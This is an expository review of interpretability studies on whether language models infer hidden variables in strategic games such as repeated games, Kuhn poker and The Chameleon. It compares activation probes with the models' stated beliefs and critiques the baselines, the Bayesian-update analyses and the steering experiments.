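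Sobotka and colleagues compared two ways of finding out what a model has inferred. The internal probe is a linear probe on the activation at the last token of a prompt that asks for the next move. The verbal probe gives the model the same history but asks about the hidden variable, and the model has to answer at once. This was the outcome:

| Game | Hidden variable | Games tested | More accurate probe |
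|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated game | Opponent's probability of each move | 800 | Internal |
| Repeated game, before any moves | Nash equilibrium | 800 | Internal |
| Kuhn poker | An opponent's card | 400 | Internal |
| The Chameleon | Who the chameleon is | 230 | Internal |
| The Chameleon | The secret word | 230 | Verbal |

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy. It can be computed from the payoffs in the prompt, so decoding it does not count as awareness of another agent. The other four variables concern what another player does, holds or knows.

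The internal probes also beat both random guessing and always giving the most common answer. Random guessing is a slightly weak baseline for the chameleon's identity, because an informed player is never the chameleon. A probe that read only the player's own seat number could therefore score 33% instead of 25%.

### Why trained probes beat the models' answers

Sobotka and colleagues use the term "observation-belief gap" for the difference between the true hidden variable and what one can recover from the model. They conclude that the models infer more than they report. But the comparison favours the internal probes, because those probes were trained on thousands of games labelled with the right answers. The verbal probe had no training, so any bias in the model towards a particular answer lowers its score.

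*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) shows how much a habit of giving the same answer can matter. One small model always said "yes" when judging whether a conclusion followed from some premises, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. Yet the difference between its output scores for "yes" and "no" ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with a score of 0.887, where 0.5 is chance. A probe on the activations reached 0.964, so most of its apparent advantage over the model's answers was already present in the output scores.

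The exception in the table also suggests that training may explain the internal probe's advantage. The secret word was the only case where Sobotka and colleagues did not train a probe. They instead compared the activation with the model's own embedding of each candidate word, which is a cruder method, and the verbal probe did better. This doesn't prove that training explains the other four results, but adjusting the models' stated answers on the same training games would be a fairer test.

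Language models do seem to miss evidence in the prompt when they state their beliefs. Ilanyan and Jain, in *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, asked Llama-3.1-70B about its opponent's hand in two-player poker and collected 1,084 answers. They calculated one ideal belief from the cards alone and another from both the cards and the opponent's actions. The model's answers were closer to the belief based on cards alone, by a small but statistically clear margin of 0.014 on a scale from 0 to 1.

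### How much the prompt already gives away

A linear probe might recover an opponent's strategy just by adding up the moves in the prompt. Sobotka and colleagues tested this on Llama by training the same kind of linear predictor directly on the past moves and payoffs, the payoff table, the round number and any description of the opponent's possible types.

This baseline predicted the opponent's strategy almost as well as the internal probe did. The share of rounds in which the opponent has played A is already a good estimate of that strategy, so the probe's success here is weak evidence that the model has inferred anything. The baseline stayed near chance on the equilibrium and the opponent's type, while the internal probe did clearly better.

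To identify the type, a player must compare the moves with what each type would do. In one of the paper's prompts, the first type plays A 28% of the time and the second 63%. Many As therefore point to the second type, but in another game the percentages could be swapped. As with disc colours in Othello, a weighted sum can't handle both cases, so the network must perform some nonlinear step. This step can be as simple as checking which stated probability is closer to the observed frequency.

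Random layers can also produce useful nonlinear combinations, as might have happened in the landmark-covering agents, but the description-length results make this less likely here. The activations in the early layers gave no compression of the type labels. Compression rose to 1.85 in Llama's layer 40, 1.82 in Qwen's layer 50 and 1.20 in gpt-oss's layer 20. If any stack of nonlinear layers were enough, some of the improvement should probably have appeared earlier.

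Sobotka and colleagues ran the raw-information baseline only on the repeated games. Kuhn poker needs one too, because a large bet may indicate a high card even if the model infers nothing about it. In *Before the Choice* (2026), which studies a different task, a baseline using seven features of the text and the model's own choice was right 19.5% of the time, compared with 2.0% for a probe on the activations. Comparing the probe only with chance would not have shown that the baseline did better.

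These scores also need to be compared with the best achievable score. With the probabilities of 28% and 63%, an ideal observer would name the right type 67.5% of the time after one round and about 85% of the time after eight. A probe that scored 80% might therefore be close to the best achievable score.

### How the estimates get worse

Sobotka and colleagues tested three versions of the task, each making the type harder to infer. In the first, the prompt gives each type's probabilities. In the second, these probabilities differ between red and blue rounds, so the model also has to keep track of colours. In the third, the prompt gives only each type's payoffs, and the model must first work out the equilibrium strategies. Probe accuracy fell below 65% in the second version and sometimes approached chance in the third. A probe with two hidden layers showed the same decline, so the linear probe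 was not just missing information stored in a nonlinear form.

The best possible accuracy also differs between the versions. In the paper's three example prompts, an ideal observer who had seen one round would be correct roughly 68%, 77% and 60% of the time, assuming that the third opponent plays its equilibrium strategy. The colours add evidence, so the first drop in accuracy looks like a real failure. Part of the decline in the third version may occur because the types are harder to tell apart.

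The models did not always play worse when their estimates were worse. In a related test, Llama chose the best response 94% of the time in the third version and Qwen 86%, both higher than in the first version. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that the models may act directly on the moves and payoffs without identifying the opponent's type. Another possibility is that the choice made little difference. When an opponent plays a mixed equilibrium strategy, the other player's two moves earn the same on average. In the example prompt, A and B would each earn about 6.4 points against the first type, so a score for choosing the better one would mean very little.

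Sobotka and colleagues also trained a probe on Llama's activations in round 15 to recover the opponent's move in each earlier round. The first and latest moves were the easiest to recover and the middle ones the hardest, much as people remember the start and end of a list better than the middle. The researchers warn that an opponent could exploit this pattern by cooperating early and cheating in the middle.

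This claim goes further than the evidence, because how easily a move can be decoded does not show how much it affects the estimate. When an opponent's probabilities are fixed, only the number of As and Bs matters, so a model could keep that count and lose the individual moves without making its estimate worse. A direct test would be to change one past move in the prompt and measure the effect on the estimate, repeating this for each round.

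A further experiment compared changes in belief with Bayes' rule. Let b_t(z) be the probability that a probe gives to type z after round t. The observed and ideal updates are

```
observed = log [b_t(z) / b_t(z')] − log [b_(t−1)(z) / b_(t−1)(z')]
ideal    = log [P(move | z) / P(move | z')]
```

In the example where the first type plays A with probability 28% and the second with probability 63%, seeing the opponent play A should raise the log odds of the second type by log(0.63 / 0.28), or 0.81, in any round. In early rounds, the internal probe's updates were about the right size and correlated well with the ideal updates. By round 10, the correlation had fallen to less than half its initial value, and the updates were too small. In Kuhn poker and The Chameleon, the correlation had fallen just as much by the third turn.

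The models may react too little to late evidence, but the probe could exaggerate the effect. It computes log odds as a weighted sum of the activations. The transformers that Shai and colleagues trained on hidden Markov models seemed to represent beliefs as probabilities, which hardly move once an observer is nearly sure. Evidence that raises a belief from 50% to 69% raises a 95% belief only to 98%. A linear probe that treats probabilities as log odds will show smaller and smaller updates even for an ideal observer. This can't be the whole explanation, because the models' stated beliefs drifted too.

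Poker also has a selection effect, since a hand reaches its later turns only if enough players stay in. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) describes a comparable bias in a board game with a hidden piece. One of its measures scored a model's stated belief about a square only when the model captured a piece there, and the easiest pieces to capture are less likely to be the hidden one.

### From an estimate to a move

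To test whether the models use these estimates, Sobotka and colleagues added the internal probe's direction to the activations at one layer. In poker, for example, they pushed the model's estimate of the opponent's card towards a higher card. They then checked whether the model's play moved closer to how it plays when the opponent really has such a card. In the repeated games, play shifted in the expected direction in about 70% of trials, where chance is 50%. For gpt-oss in Kuhn poker, it did so in only about 50%.

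They conclude that the estimates have a weak causal influence. The method may partly explain this, since the best direction for reading a belief may not be the best one for changing it, as in the transformers trained on interacting automata. Later layers can also attend directly to the opponent's moves in the prompt.

Edits can have large effects in games like these when they target the model's own choice. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, studied the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. They found a direction in Llama-3-8B that separates cooperation from defection. Setting its value at one position in one layer moved the choice from certain defection to near-certain cooperation. This effect depended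 on the words "Cooperate" and "Defect".

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's probe for the opponent's past behaviour was 100% accurate at every layer, but only because the opponent had made the same move in every round of each test history. Turning off the five attention heads that attended most to those moves changed the probability of cooperating by only 0.041. They also withdrew an earlier result that had seemed to show that a probe could decode the equilibrium move. That result came from mixing data from two versions of their code. The model preferred "Defect" on all 100 test prompts, so there was nothing for a probe to distinguish.

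Sobotka and colleagues next wrote the internal probe's estimate into the prompt. This changed the models' play considerably but did not consistently raise their payoffs. It did reduce Llama's bias toward the letter A. When A was the best move given the estimate, Llama often gave it a probability above 90%, but when B was best, it gave B a much lower probability. Swapping the labels showed that Llama preferred the letter itself, not the first option.

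They report that acting optimally on the decoded estimates would have improved payoffs in about 95% of the repeated games. This result doesn't depend on editing the activations, so the doubts about steering don't affect it. But the baseline is the model's average payoff, weighted by the probabilities it gives the two moves. If the model gives the better move a probability of 90%, always playing that move counts as an improvement, even though the model would have chosen it anyway at the zero-temperature setting used in the study.

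Many of the games also require no estimate of the opponent. With random payoffs, one move is better whatever the opponent does in half of all games. In the other half, a player who assumes that the opponent is equally likely to play A or B still picks the better move about 72% of the time, if all opponent strategies are equally likely. This gives

```
0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.72 = 0.86
```

A player with no information about the opponent would therefore choose correctly in about 86% of games and, by this measure, improve on any model that gave some probability to the worse move. Most of the 95% may come from the models' failure to compare payoffs or from their preference for a particular letter. The figure is good evidence that the models play badly, but much weaker evidence that they ignore what they have inferred about the opponent. The average number of points lost in games where the best move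 depends on the opponent would be more informative.

Researchers have reported similar gaps outside games against opponents. In three failures described in *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), gpt-oss-20b reported that a wall blocked its way in a grid and then walked into it. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) found that a probe separated hazardous medical cases from harmless ones with a score of 98.2%, while the model's answers flagged 45.1% of the hazards. The paper calls this a 53-point gap, but the first number measures how well the probe ranks cases and the second measures how often the model flags a hazard. A model could rank cases well and still flag too few hazards.

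### When the model can reason first

The models in these experiments had to answer immediately, which may explain part of the gap. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, Chaipat, Das and Dube (2026) studied a 14-billion-parameter model that writes out its reasoning. It played 250 repeated Prisoner's Dilemma games against five fixed strategies, such as always defecting or tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move. After every sentence of reasoning, the researchers used verbal probes, interrupting the model with multiple-choice questions about the opponent's strategy and its own next move, and recorded the probabilities of the answers.

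The answer about the opponent usually settled before the choice of move. Against an opponent that always defected, it stopped changing after a median of 29% of the reasoning, and against tit-for-tat after 88%. The choice of move settled at about 98%. Changes in the answer about the opponent also predicted later changes in the move better than the reverse. This suggests that written reasoning links the estimate of the opponent to the move more closely, although the order alone doesn't prove that one causes the other.

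Reasoning could also lead the model away from the right answer. In 94.6% of the rounds against tit-for-tat where the model settled on the wrong strategy, it had favoured the right one earlier. Chaipat and colleagues describe the model as committing too early to wrong beliefs. Some of these errors were unavoidable because the prompt showed only the last ten rounds, and if both players had defected in all ten, tit-for-tat would look the same as an opponent that always defects.

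A correct estimate of the opponent's strategy was not always necessary either. Against an opponent that played at random, the model identified the strategy only 26% of the time but gave the best move an average probability of 87%. It tended to defect when unsure, and defecting was the best move against this opponent.

Sobotka and colleagues could use only verbal probes on closed models, but got similar results. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned before answering, stated much more accurate beliefs than models that didn't, and mostly didn't show the preference for a letter. Their updates still drifted from Bayes' rule, but more slowly. GPT-5.4 mini, without reasoning, had nearly no gap between its beliefs and its moves in games with two actions. Acting on its stated beliefs would have improved its payoff in only 8.5% of those games, but in 28.1% of games with three actions. Newer models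 have since replaced all of these, so the size of the gap in current systems is unknown.

### Should the decoded variable count as a belief?

Sobotka and colleagues define an internal belief as a linear estimate of a variable that matters for playing well. They read this estimate from the activations that feed into the model's choice of move. They borrow the word "belief" from game theory, where it means a probability distribution over things a player can't observe. Their definition doesn't require the model to use the estimate, so that they can ask whether its actions ever diverge from its beliefs.

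One objection is that the probe may capture only part of what guides the model's choice, which could be a richer representation spread over many directions. In that case, steering would have a weak effect because the researchers edited the wrong thing, even if the model does act on its beliefs.

They reply that this would still be a gap between belief and action. Later layers could read the accurate estimate as easily as a linear probe does, so a model that bases its choice on something less accurate has failed to use information available to it. Probes at different layers support the view that the information was available, since the hidden variables could still be decoded in the layers where the model works out its move.

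The reply works for the claim that the models waste information, but it doesn't settle whether that information is a belief in the ordinary sense, usually something the believer acts on. Training the probe on the truth also creates a problem. Suppose a model wrongly treats its opponent as cooperative while its activations still contain a record of every defection. The probe would use that record to produce an accurate "belief" that the model doesn't hold. Studies of characters in stories avoid this problem by labelling the truth and the character's view separately.

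A probe trained on the model's own answers comes closer to that approach. Sobotka and colleagues also trained such probes and found that the models' stated beliefs were easier to decode from the activations than the truth.
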